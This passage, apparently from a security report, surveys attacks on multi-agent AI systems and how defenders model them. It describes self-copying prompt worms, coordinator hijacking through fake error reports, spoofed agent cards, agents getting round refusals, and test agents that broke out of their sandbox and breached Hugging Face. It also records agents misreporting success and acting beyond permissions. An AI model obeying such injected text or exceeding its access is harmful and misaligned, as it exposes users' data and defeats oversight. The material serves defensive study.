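The attack follows a single route, so Lockheed Martin's old rule applies and the hospital can stop it by blocking any one of the three steps. A team of attacking agents may not have this weakness. The outsider can still try again, though, because sending another email costs almost nothing.

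### Prompts that copy themselves

Early research on these attacks looked at whether injected instructions could spread without further help from the attacker. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm targeting email assistants that store incoming messages and look up old ones when drafting a reply. The malicious message gets the assistant to copy its instructions into the reply, along with private information from the mailbox. If the recipient's assistant stores the reply, the cycle can start again.

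*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the test, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant infected a new assistant. At that rate, the infection grows only if each infected assistant writes more than five messages, on average, to uninfected assistants before someone cleans it up. A busy office could easily exceed that, but only if the recipients' assistants also store and retrieve messages automatically. Cohen and colleagues ran the worm in a closed test system, so the result shows that it is feasible but gives little indication of how far it would spread through public email.

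*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents inside a single application. A reader agent read emails, PDFs and web pages in which the researchers had planted instructions, then passed its output down a line of other agents. To steal data, the attack had to take over at least three agents: the reader, one that could open a file of invented personal details, and one that could write code to send those details out. This is nearly the same chain as the hospital's.

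The researchers compared instructions that copied themselves with instructions that did not. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. When every agent saw the whole conversation, the non-copying version was slightly better at stealing data from larger groups, probably because the agents didn't also have to copy the instructions. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, self-copying attacks on GPT-4o led to harmful actions more than 80 percent of the time.

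When an attack failed, GPT-4o, the stronger model, had usually ignored it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often tried to follow the instructions and got them wrong. But when GPT-4o did follow an attack's instructions, it carried them out more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met in pairs. The prompt spread from one infected agent to all 10 agents in a small town in 4.7 turns, and to all 50 in a larger one in about 11. Since the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, full infection would take at least four turns for 10 agents and six for 50. The prompt spread like this only if it also got the agents' memory system to rate it as highly important; otherwise it died out after three turns. How an application chooses what its agents remember may therefore matter as much as how well the model resists the prompt.

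### Hijacking the coordinator

Lee and Tiwari tested prompts that told agents to abandon their tasks. Triedman and colleagues instead left the user's task in place and invented an obstacle to it. In their attack, a user asks a team of agents to look at a web page containing text that looks like an error report. The coordinator tries to get past the supposed error by having another agent run the attacker's program.

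Tests of the attack covered three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents, with two OpenAI models and two Google models from 2024. The reported success rate averaged 45 to 64 percent across models, depending on the coordinator. Simple averages of each model's rates are higher, at 49 to 77 percent. Older prompt-injection texts succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in the same systems.

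GPT-4o teams never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it in 58 to 90 percent of attempts when the request was disguised as an error on a web page. The disguise probably works because getting around errors is part of an agent's job. Irregular's research system similarly treated "access denied" as a problem to solve, although no outsider had written that message.

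Good behaviour by one agent did not reliably protect the team. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added a warning, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the program to be run. In another run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself. It added a comment saying not to execute the code, but a third agent executed it. Testing each agent separately would have missed both failures.

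Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. It is still prompt injection under the broader definition used here. The distinction helps defenders mainly because a filter for orders to "ignore previous instructions" would not detect a false error report.

### False identities between agents

An attacker may not need to hijack an agent if the victim's coordinator will choose the attacker's own agent. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers work together. Each agent has an "agent card" with its name, a description of what it does and an address. A coordinator can use these cards to decide which agent to use.

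Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, copied the card of a flight-booking agent, changed the copy's address, and asked two models to choose an agent for 106 booking requests. They varied the text on the cards to see what influenced the choice:

| Difference between the cards | Result |
|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | The shorter name won about 97% of the time |
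| One description was three times as long | The longer description won about 90% of the time |
| One description was positive and the other negative | The positive description won about 98% of the time |
| The descriptions were closer in tone | The more positive one won 84% of the time |

The 84 percent figure is the most realistic of these, because a genuine booking agent is unlikely to describe itself negatively. The test measured only which agent was selected, not any harm afterwards. But if the hospital chose its dispatch agent this way, a fake one could receive the patient list without any prompt injection.

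Qiao and colleagues also tested whether a coordinator would pass malicious requests on to agents beneath it. One of those agents held a secret key and had orders not to reveal it. It never revealed the key in five runs with a single request, but did so in three of five when the request was repeated up to 15 times. Another agent read a sensitive file in two of five runs when asked plainly and in all five when the request described the file as harmless. If that reassurance had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 12. The model was also small and old, and the researchers typed the requests as users, so these results are weak evidence about what an outsider could do by email.

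### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a less artificial setting. They ran six agents on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and gave them email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and command-line access. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but then forwarded the entire email with the number in it. One agent recognised an impostor using its owner's display name, because the user ID was wrong. In a new private conversation, without access to the earlier exchange, the agent accepted the same impostor and deleted its own memory files on request.

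The case closest to an infection involved an agent called Ash. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added new rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to persuade another agent to shut down. Ash also shared the document with a fellow agent without being asked. The study does not report a second agent obeying the planted rules.

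More obvious attacks failed. An agent refused to broadcast a message with hidden instructions for other agents and rejected more than 14 variations of a request that used fake administrator tags. The constitution may have worked because it looked like a shared project and its harmful rules came later. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate how common they are, and they did not record every failed attempt. The hospital therefore cannot use their cases to estimate how often its own agents would give in.

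### How much evidence there is

Research on attacks between agents is still a small part of the field. *Agents of Chaos*, a systematic review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), catalogues 284 attacks on AI agents from 98 sources. Only 18 of them, about 6 percent, depend mainly on interaction between agents. This is a share of published attacks, not a measure of how often such attacks happen or how much harm they do. It also depends on how the reviewers searched for and classified attacks. Their dedicated search for multi-agent attacks yielded 8 candidate sources, compared with 71 from their broad search, and they put an attack in another class if passing through several agents was incidental to it.

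In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 22 attack studies that had released code, data or other materials. Six used several agents, and 10 of the 11 security benchmarks they examined tested single agents. Studies also define success differently. Baek and colleagues suggest distinguishing between a changed response, a changed plan or action, and a verified effect on a system. Triedman and colleagues' attack had a verified effect because the malicious program ran, while the agent-card test only changed which agent the coordinator chose.

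It is not clear which arrangement of agents is safest. Baek and colleagues describe one study in which agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to message tampering, and another in which chains leaked relatively little private information. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different attackers and harms.

Some evidence comes from commercial products. In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot. According to Chhabra and colleagues, an email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. EchoLeak involved one assistant, not a chain, and Chhabra and colleagues name no victims. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reviews 36 prompt-injection incidents, including AgentHopper, a demonstration of instructions spreading between coding assistants through shared code repositories. The attacker could keep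 sending commands through prompts, without installing conventional malware, in only two of the 36.

These cases show that such attacks are possible in real products, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals use them. Victims could easily overlook such an attack because their logs would show their own agents taking permitted actions.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent the injection itself. The hospital's three agents each satisfied the principle already, so the hospital also has to apply it to the chain as a whole. For example, it could require a person's approval whenever a task that began with an outside email would send patient data outside the hospital.

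Hardy's remedy was to have each request carry the authority needed to fulfill it. In the hospital example, software outside the model would record that the request came from a stranger's email, and the records agent would act with only the stranger's rights. Because the stranger has none, the theft would fail however convincing the email was. The same rule would block a family doctor who emails to ask for a patient's test results, unless the hospital could verify the doctor's identity another way. The hospital would lose some of the convenience that led it to use agents.

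### Separating instructions from data

Developers can also label outside text to make the model less likely to follow instructions in it. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack success rate by only 5 percent. Marking agents' text with a special symbol still let 76 percent of attacks through once the researchers adapted the attack. Using both methods together stopped every attack. Combining the name label with a standing instruction never to alter the user's request reduced the success rate to 3 percent.

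Even a 3 percent success rate may be too high when the attacker can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Lee and Tiwari used only handwritten attacks and warn that automatically generated ones may get past their labels. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to eight defences succeeded half the time.

The wording of an agent's standing instructions can also greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In a single-agent test by Qiao and colleagues, hidden text on a web page changed the agent's behaviour in 90 percent of 50 runs. When the researchers told the agent what not to do, the attack succeeded every time. When they also gave it a specific response to use, success fell to 4 percent. Such instructions are easy to add, but they still rely on the model to prioritise them over the hidden text.

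### Checks between agents

Agents can sometimes warn each other. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug pointed out that the researcher was using the same approach on both, and Mira adopted a stricter policy.

The same two agents also showed how such a check can fail. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Doug and Mira correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen, then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the warning had been true, the check would have led them to trust the impostor.

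A checking agent is more useful if it runs on a different model or has information that the other agents lack. Verifying identity solves only part of the problem. A secure login would have exposed the researcher who borrowed an owner's display name, but a hijacked mail assistant would still identify itself correctly when it asked for the patient list. For the hospital, a simple rule in ordinary software may be more dependable. For example, the rule could let the dispatch agent send patient data only to addresses on an approved list. Text in an email cannot override such a rule, provided that the agents cannot edit the list.

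Few of these defences have been thoroughly tested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular defence to a particular attack. Researchers had tested 278 of those pairings, and the protection was strong in only 32. Only 2 of the 452 defences in the review dealt with recovery. The hospital might block the malicious email but still have copies of the email's instructions in its agents' memories, where a later task could retrieve them.

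## Finding out who is behind an attack by AI agents

If a stranger's email leads a hospital's AI agents to send out the patient list, the logs show only activity by the hospital's own accounts. Attribution means finding out who is behind an attack. It helps the hospital defend itself, because an intruder's earlier break-ins suggest where to look for hidden ways back in. Governments must identify attackers before they can punish them, and the threat of punishment deters few people who expect to stay anonymous. Victims who want compensation also need to know whom to sue.

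These uses require different amounts of certainty. To clean up its network, the hospital may only need to know that the same intruder broke into a clinic last month, while a court needs to know who the intruder is.

### The usual clues

Investigators mostly compare a new attack with older ones, looking at the intruder's tools, habits (such as working hours or favourite commands), infrastructure (the servers and accounts the attack runs through), language and choice of targets. Overlaps let them group attacks, but they often can't identify who carried them out. In a case from May 2026 summarised by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer linked a malware campaign on Hugging Face to malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, because the two shared infrastructure. This suggested one coordinated actor, but nobody had confirmed who it was.

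A clue is stronger evidence if few other attackers would leave it. Suppose investigators put the odds that a known gang carried out an attack at 1 to 20. They then find a program that the gang uses in 80 percent of its attacks and other attackers use in 1 percent of theirs. The discovery is 80 times as likely if the gang is responsible, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If other attackers used the program in 40 percent of their attacks, the discovery would be only twice as likely, and the probability would rise to 9 percent.

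### What AI agents hide and what they leave behind

AI agents make several of the usual clues to an attacker's identity less useful because more attackers now leave the same ones. Anyone can download attack frameworks such as CAIRN and PentAGI, and two groups that run the same framework on the same model may leave very similar traces. Google's researchers now assume that all threat actors use AI in some way, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so signs of AI use do not rule anyone out.

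| Clue | What AI agents hide | What may still identify the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Many groups share the same models and frameworks | Changes the operator made to them |
| Habits | Agents work at all hours, and the model picks the commands | The times at which a person starts runs or approves steps |
| Infrastructure | Agents can quickly set up new accounts on public services | Keys and payments for the AI models |
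| Language | A model can write fluently in many languages | Prompts, notes and comments in the code |
| Targets | Cheap attacks can hit almost anyone | The goal in the operator's instructions |

An operator has to give agents written instructions, which may include the purpose of the attack, something a human intruder need not write down. If the agents run on a commercial model, its developer can also link their requests to a customer account. Anthropic was able to observe GTG-1002's activity this way.

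However, most of these files are on the attacker's side. The hospital would see the commands that reach its server but not the prompt that led to them. Investigators usually depend on the operator making a mistake or on help from a company that hosts the model or the servers.

### The Russian comments in exploit_agent

The operator of exploit_agent, the system that turned software fixes into exploits, was careless. Google attributes the system to Russian speakers but names no group or state. According to Otto, the attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, including one in a configuration file with instructions to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat.

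The comments are reasonable evidence of the language somebody worked in. They would be weaker evidence if Google had found them on a victim's computer, where an intruder might plant them to mislead investigators. Someone could also plant them on an exposed server, and a language model makes this very easy because it can translate every comment in a program within minutes.

An AI coding assistant may have written the comments, since advice to keep secret keys out of a chat sounds like something one would produce. In that case, the comments are probably in Russian because the person using the assistant wrote to it in Russian, and Google's conclusion still holds. But whoever built the system may have passed it on to somebody else, and then the comments would reveal little about who ran the attacks.

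None of this identifies a government, because Russian speakers live in many countries and include criminals as well as spies. The victims don't identify one either, since French media and education websites might interest a state or might just have been slow to install fixes. Google was right to report only the language. The same report links another automated attack framework to China, so Google is evidently willing to name a country when it thinks it has enough evidence.

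### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not who was behind the attack or which model the agents used. It thought the system was built on software for security research. For the model, it suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on models that their developer was testing.

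The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, at first without any sign of a connection. The OpenAI technical report describes how the two cases came together on 20 July:

- OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had kept stolen data and attack code. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in.
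- Hugging Face's investigators had come across the same storage account.
- They had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal software store.

The matching credentials were only suggestive, since two unrelated intruders can steal or find the same password. The shared storage account was stronger evidence. The network name pointed to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have been another victim whose server the intruder had passed through. OpenAI could determine which was true because it had records of its own test runs.

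On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Its records showed that the unreleased research model carried out the main chain of the attack, while agents on GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role, which included repeating an exploit on another server and copying some rows of private data. Hugging Face could hardly have worked out which model did what from its own logs.

It took five days to identify the company behind the attack, but this is a poor guide to how long it would take to identify criminals, because a gang would not call its victim to ask for stolen passwords to be cancelled.

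### Which model, which operator, which builder and who answers

"Who did it?" can mean four different things when AI agents carry out an attack.

| | Hugging Face | exploit_agent | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Mostly an unreleased research model, partly GPT-5.6 Sol | A mix of frontier and locally hosted models | Claude |
| Who operated it? | OpenAI | Unidentified Russian speakers | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state |
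| Who built it? | OpenAI built the models and the test environment | Several developers built the models, and an unidentified person or group built the system around them | Anthropic built Claude, and the group built the framework around it |
| Who answers for the damage? | In dispute | The operators, if anyone can find them | The operators, and perhaps the state behind them |

In a deliberate attack, the operator matters most. When no operator intended the attack, investigators can answer the first three questions and still not know who should pay for the damage. Suppose the hospital's troubleshooting agent breaks into a supplier's database to look up an error message. The hospital operated the agent, a software firm assembled it, and another company trained the model. The hospital may have given the agent far too much access. The software firm may have promised that the agent would ask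 before doing anything risky, and the model's developer may have known that it often didn't. Each could have prevented the break-in, so a fair answer depends on what each knew and how easily it could have acted.

Responsibility was also divided in some of the real incidents. Irregular supplied the exercises in which Anthropic's models got online, and Anthropic had misunderstood the arrangement. The division was simpler at OpenAI because ExploitGym's maintainers, who were outside the company, had no part in running the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes.

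An assessor may list an AI system as a threat agent, but that does not make the system answerable for the damage, since it owns nothing and no court can fine it. Criminal law also fits these cases poorly, because computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to gain access without permission. Robert Morris did not mean to cause damage when he released the Morris worm in 1988, but he did mean it to enter other people's computers, and he was convicted. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack practice targets. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew this. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

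### California's lawsuit

Governments have so far relied mainly on civil law. A group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or safe roads.

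California does not have to show that anybody wanted the attack. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it contained and monitored its tests. OpenAI let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, which supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

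The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, since the attack mainly harmed one company. California argues that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the complaint's introduction does not give the number of cases that affected anyone outside OpenAI. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and only a small number of cases in which models used publicly exposed credentials on other services.

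California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to stronger safeguards and its published reports. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California's complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. This is open to challenge, because OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own alert to the day before the two companies compared evidence. The earlier date may not help OpenAI much, since the attack was already over by then.

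### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has demanded records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

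The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can therefore examine whether the companies' safety promises matched what they did, without first deciding whether an AI system can be at fault. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### The European Union and the research exemption

The European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies under the EU's AI Act. It has sent each of them two sets of questions and received the second set of answers on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. The Commission refuses to publish the number of incidents or how many affected the EU.

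The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not apply to these activities. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but argues that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, giving the example of Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

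Scannell's reading is more natural, since a test doesn't obviously stop being a test when it goes wrong. But it would also give companies the most freedom at the stage when they run their models with the fewest safeguards. The Commission may be able to avoid this problem. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

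Whether Europe's rules apply may also depend on which model acted. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when its agents joined the attack. The research model was never meant for release, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it. The Commission could therefore have its strongest case over GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model did less of the damage.

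A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had found no breach and said it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported planned investigations that could open in December or be delayed until January. Neither company immediately commented on the report.

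## How defenders build threat models for AI attackers

A victim may not learn who attacked it for months, if ever, so defenders use threat models to plan for attackers they can't name. To build one, they diagram the system, ask what could go wrong, decide what to do about it, and later check whether their answers were right. The three best-established methods differ mainly in how defenders identify what could go wrong, and each relies on assumptions about the attacker that may not hold for AI agents.

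### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft devised STRIDE in 1999. The assessor draws the system's components and the data that flows between them, then asks about six kinds of harm at each one. The initials of the six kinds spell the name. For the hospital's records agent, which can query the patient database, the answers might be:

| Threat | At the records agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A program pretending to be the mail assistant sends it a request |
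| Tampering | Somebody changes the notes in its memory |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove who asked for a query |
| Information disclosure | It gives the patient list to someone with no right to it |
| Denial of service | A flood of requests stops it from answering doctors |
| Elevation of privilege | It gains an administrator's rights |

STRIDE requires few assumptions about the attacker and does not cover skill or motive. An assessor would therefore list the last threat whether a gang gave the agent its orders or the agent was just looking for a file. This makes STRIDE better suited to AI agents than one might expect of a method from 1999.

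It works less well for harm that arises from several components together. In the theft of the patient list by email, the hospital's three agents all stayed within their permissions, and an assessor who examined them one at a time could easily have approved each one. Examining the data flows helps only if the assessor has drawn them all. Nobody at OpenAI would have drawn a flow of messages between test agents through the software store, because the system wasn't designed to have one.

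### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it into steps. Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, and others are steps the attacker must complete as a set.

Suppose an outsider wants the hospital's patient records. They could bribe a clerk for $5,000. Or they could trick the receptionist into revealing her password, for $200, and then pay $3,000 for an exploit for the records server. The assessor adds up the costs of steps that belong together and takes the cheapest of the alternatives, so the attack costs $3,200. If an AI agent can write the exploit for $100, the attack costs $300. If the hospital then fixes the flaw, the cheapest attack is the bribe, at $5,000. (All these prices are invented.)

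The method assumes an attacker who wants the outcome at the top of the tree and chooses sensibly among the branches. Both assumptions suit a gang that uses AI agents, where the assessor only has to update the cost of each branch, but not an agent that causes harm while doing its job. The hospital's troubleshooting agent was trying to make a server faster, and no defender would put that goal at the top of an attack tree. The assessor can instead put the harmful event at the top, whether or not anyone intends it.

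An ordinary attack tree also cannot show agents passing their progress to one another, which can greatly change the odds of success. Large trees are also laborious to draw. Programs can build similar diagrams, called attack graphs, from vulnerability scans and network maps. These programs depend heavily on databases of known vulnerabilities and on attack models written by experts (T Y and Nath, 2026, *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*), so a zero-day would not appear in their graphs.

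### MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers have done, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, such as lateral movement) and techniques (how they do it). The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. Its section on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A defender can go through the list and ask which techniques their organisation would notice or block.

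This approach assumes that future attackers will behave like past ones. So far, that assumption has held up well for attackers who use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 13,873 actions, all of which fitted existing ATT&CK categories.

But the catalogue did not capture what made the most worrying attackers different. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Anthropic attributes the group's high score to the way its software chained the techniques together and let Claude decide what to try next. ATT&CK v18, the version then in use, had no entry for this.

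The attackers' technical skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28, so it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. This casts doubt on the many rating schemes that begin with skill. However, Anthropic's score measures how concerning a case of misuse is, partly by how much the model contributed. It does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and skill could still matter a lot for that.

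MITRE has since added techniques that it describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled", along with a campaign entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. New entries would not fully solve the problem, because the order of the steps and the speed of the decisions are properties of a whole attack. Attack Flow, a companion tool now in its fourth version, comes closer. Defenders can use it to connect the evidence from an incident into a sequence, according to *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group that works with companies.

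### Schemes written for AI systems

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue in the same format for attacks on AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has expanded the catalogue's coverage of AI agents and moved to monthly releases, so the counts have probably grown.

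MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for each technique in ATLAS, a feature that other catalogues could usefully copy. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realised" if a real attacker has used it. The labels help assessors decide which entries to deal with first, but assessors shouldn't read them as probabilities, since a feasible technique may become common next month.

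Most of OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, concerns attacks on agents or through them, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Three entries go beyond such attacks to cover insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from agent to agent, and "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function and may do harm even though each action looks legitimate.

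The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the MAESTRO threat-modeling framework in 2025. It divides an AI system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace or network where agents interact. The assessor looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers, such as a misaligned goal that spreads from one agent to others.

A more formal scheme comes from Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*. It describes a system as

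*S = ⟨A, K, T, E⟩*

where *A* is the set of agents, *K* their shared knowledge base, *T* the tools they can use and *E* the environment in which they run. Each agent has a function *f(x, s)*, which gives the series of tool calls it makes when it receives input *x* and the system is in state *s*.

Ge then defines prompt injection as an attack that adds text *δ* to the input *x*, making it *x′*. The attack succeeds if *f(x′, s)* differs from *f(x, s)* and includes a tool call the agent is not authorised to make. Ge defines two other attacks similarly. In one, the attacker plants a false entry in *K*, and in the other, the attacker publishes a plug-in that does more than its declared permissions allow.

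All three attacks begin with an outsider, so the definition does not cover an agent that makes an unauthorised call without outside interference. If the hospital's troubleshooting agent exploits a flaw to read a file, *f(x, s)* already includes the unauthorised call and there is no *δ*. An assessor could cover this case by dropping the requirement that the input has changed.

The scheme also has no separate element for messages between agents. Agents can influence one another through shared knowledge (*K*), but OpenAI's test agents turned the software store, which was part of the environment (*E*), into their own *K*. An assessor should therefore treat any part of the environment that two agents can both read and write as possible shared knowledge.

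Sophos, whose classification of AI threats is meant for quickly labelling incidents, separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. Sophos points out that ATLAS concentrates on the targeting and that attacks carried out with AI sit at its edges. A comparison of all five schemes shows that most of them treat the AI system mainly as something to protect:

| Scheme | Version | AI as target | AI as attacker's tool | AI as possible attacker |
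|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Monthly releases; counts above from May 2026 | Main subject | At the edges | No |
| OWASP's agentic list | December 2025 | Main subject | No | Yes, as rogue agents |
| MAESTRO | 2025 | Main subject | No | Partly, through misaligned goals |
| Ge | 2026 | Only subject | No | No |
| Sophos | 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

A defender who uses only one of these will miss some threats. The simplest remedy is probably to use ATT&CK for attackers who have AI tools, use one of the newer lists for attacks on the organisation's agents, and add the agents themselves to the list of threat agents by hand.

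### AI agents as insiders

Companies already have a threat model for insiders, people who hold valid credentials and might do harm. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* relays advice from the consultancy McKinsey to treat agentic AI as a "digital insider". Cisco Talos recommends giving agents the same roles and access limits as staff, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would.

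Comparing an AI agent to an employee captures the most important point, which is that a firewall does nothing against someone who is already inside and logged in. The organisation therefore has to limit what each account can reach and record what it does. The comparison also discourages people from giving an agent an administrator's key for convenience, since few of them would give one to a new employee.

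Talos's standard is too lenient unless the organisation also limits how fast an agent can act, because an agent can use the same permissions as a person thousands of times an hour. A clerk who is allowed to open any patient's file could in theory read them all, but it would take years and somebody would notice.

Insiders also differ from one another, whereas a firm's 40 coding agents may all be copies of one model. If one agent follows a planted instruction, the rest may well follow it too, so the firm has to plan for all 40 making the same mistake at once, which it rarely has to do for 40 employees.

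People who steal data usually do so deliberately, so investigators look for a motive, such as debts or a missed promotion. An AI agent has no such motive. Talos observes that an agent can destroy or expose data while successfully completing its task, so a manager who judges it by whether the task was completed would see no problem.

In some respects, agents are easier to control than people. An organisation can check every command an agent wants to run before it runs, a level of supervision that employees would not accept. Talos suggests that the person or program checking the commands should judge their consequences without regard to the agent's goal, because a checker focused on finishing the task may accept a bad reason for a dangerous step. The organisation can also test an agent in the same situation a thousand times, or erase its memory and start again.

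### A threat model for a firm with coding agents

Suppose a software firm has 40 developers, each with a coding agent. The agents read bug reports from customers, download public software packages through a shared package store, and can publish packages there for one another. Each agent holds a key to the firm's cloud account, which contains the customer database. The numbers below are invented, and another assessor could reasonably choose others.

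The firm starts by listing its threat agents. The obvious ones are a criminal group, a developer with a grudge, and an outsider who publishes poisoned packages or plants instructions in a bug report. The firm then adds its own coding agents, first individually and then as a group, although nobody wants them to do harm. It also considers other people's AI agents that have strayed, like those that broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't list these separately because they would probably arrive by the same route as the criminals and meet the same defences.

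Next it draws the routes as an attack tree, with a harmful event at the top:

- Somebody or something gets into the cloud account without permission.
  - From outside: a flaw in a server exposed to the internet, then a key stored on that server.
  - From inside: a developer misuses their own key.
  - Through a coding agent:
    - The agent installs a poisoned package, which copies its key.
    - The agent follows instructions planted in a bug report.
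    - The agent is refused access to something it needs and finds a way round.
    - The agent reads how another agent got round a refusal, in a note left in the package store, and does the same.

The last branch is easy to overlook because the package store is not meant for communication. STRIDE would help because the assessor would check the store for tampering and find that every agent can write to it.

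The firm now estimates how often each route leads to an incident:

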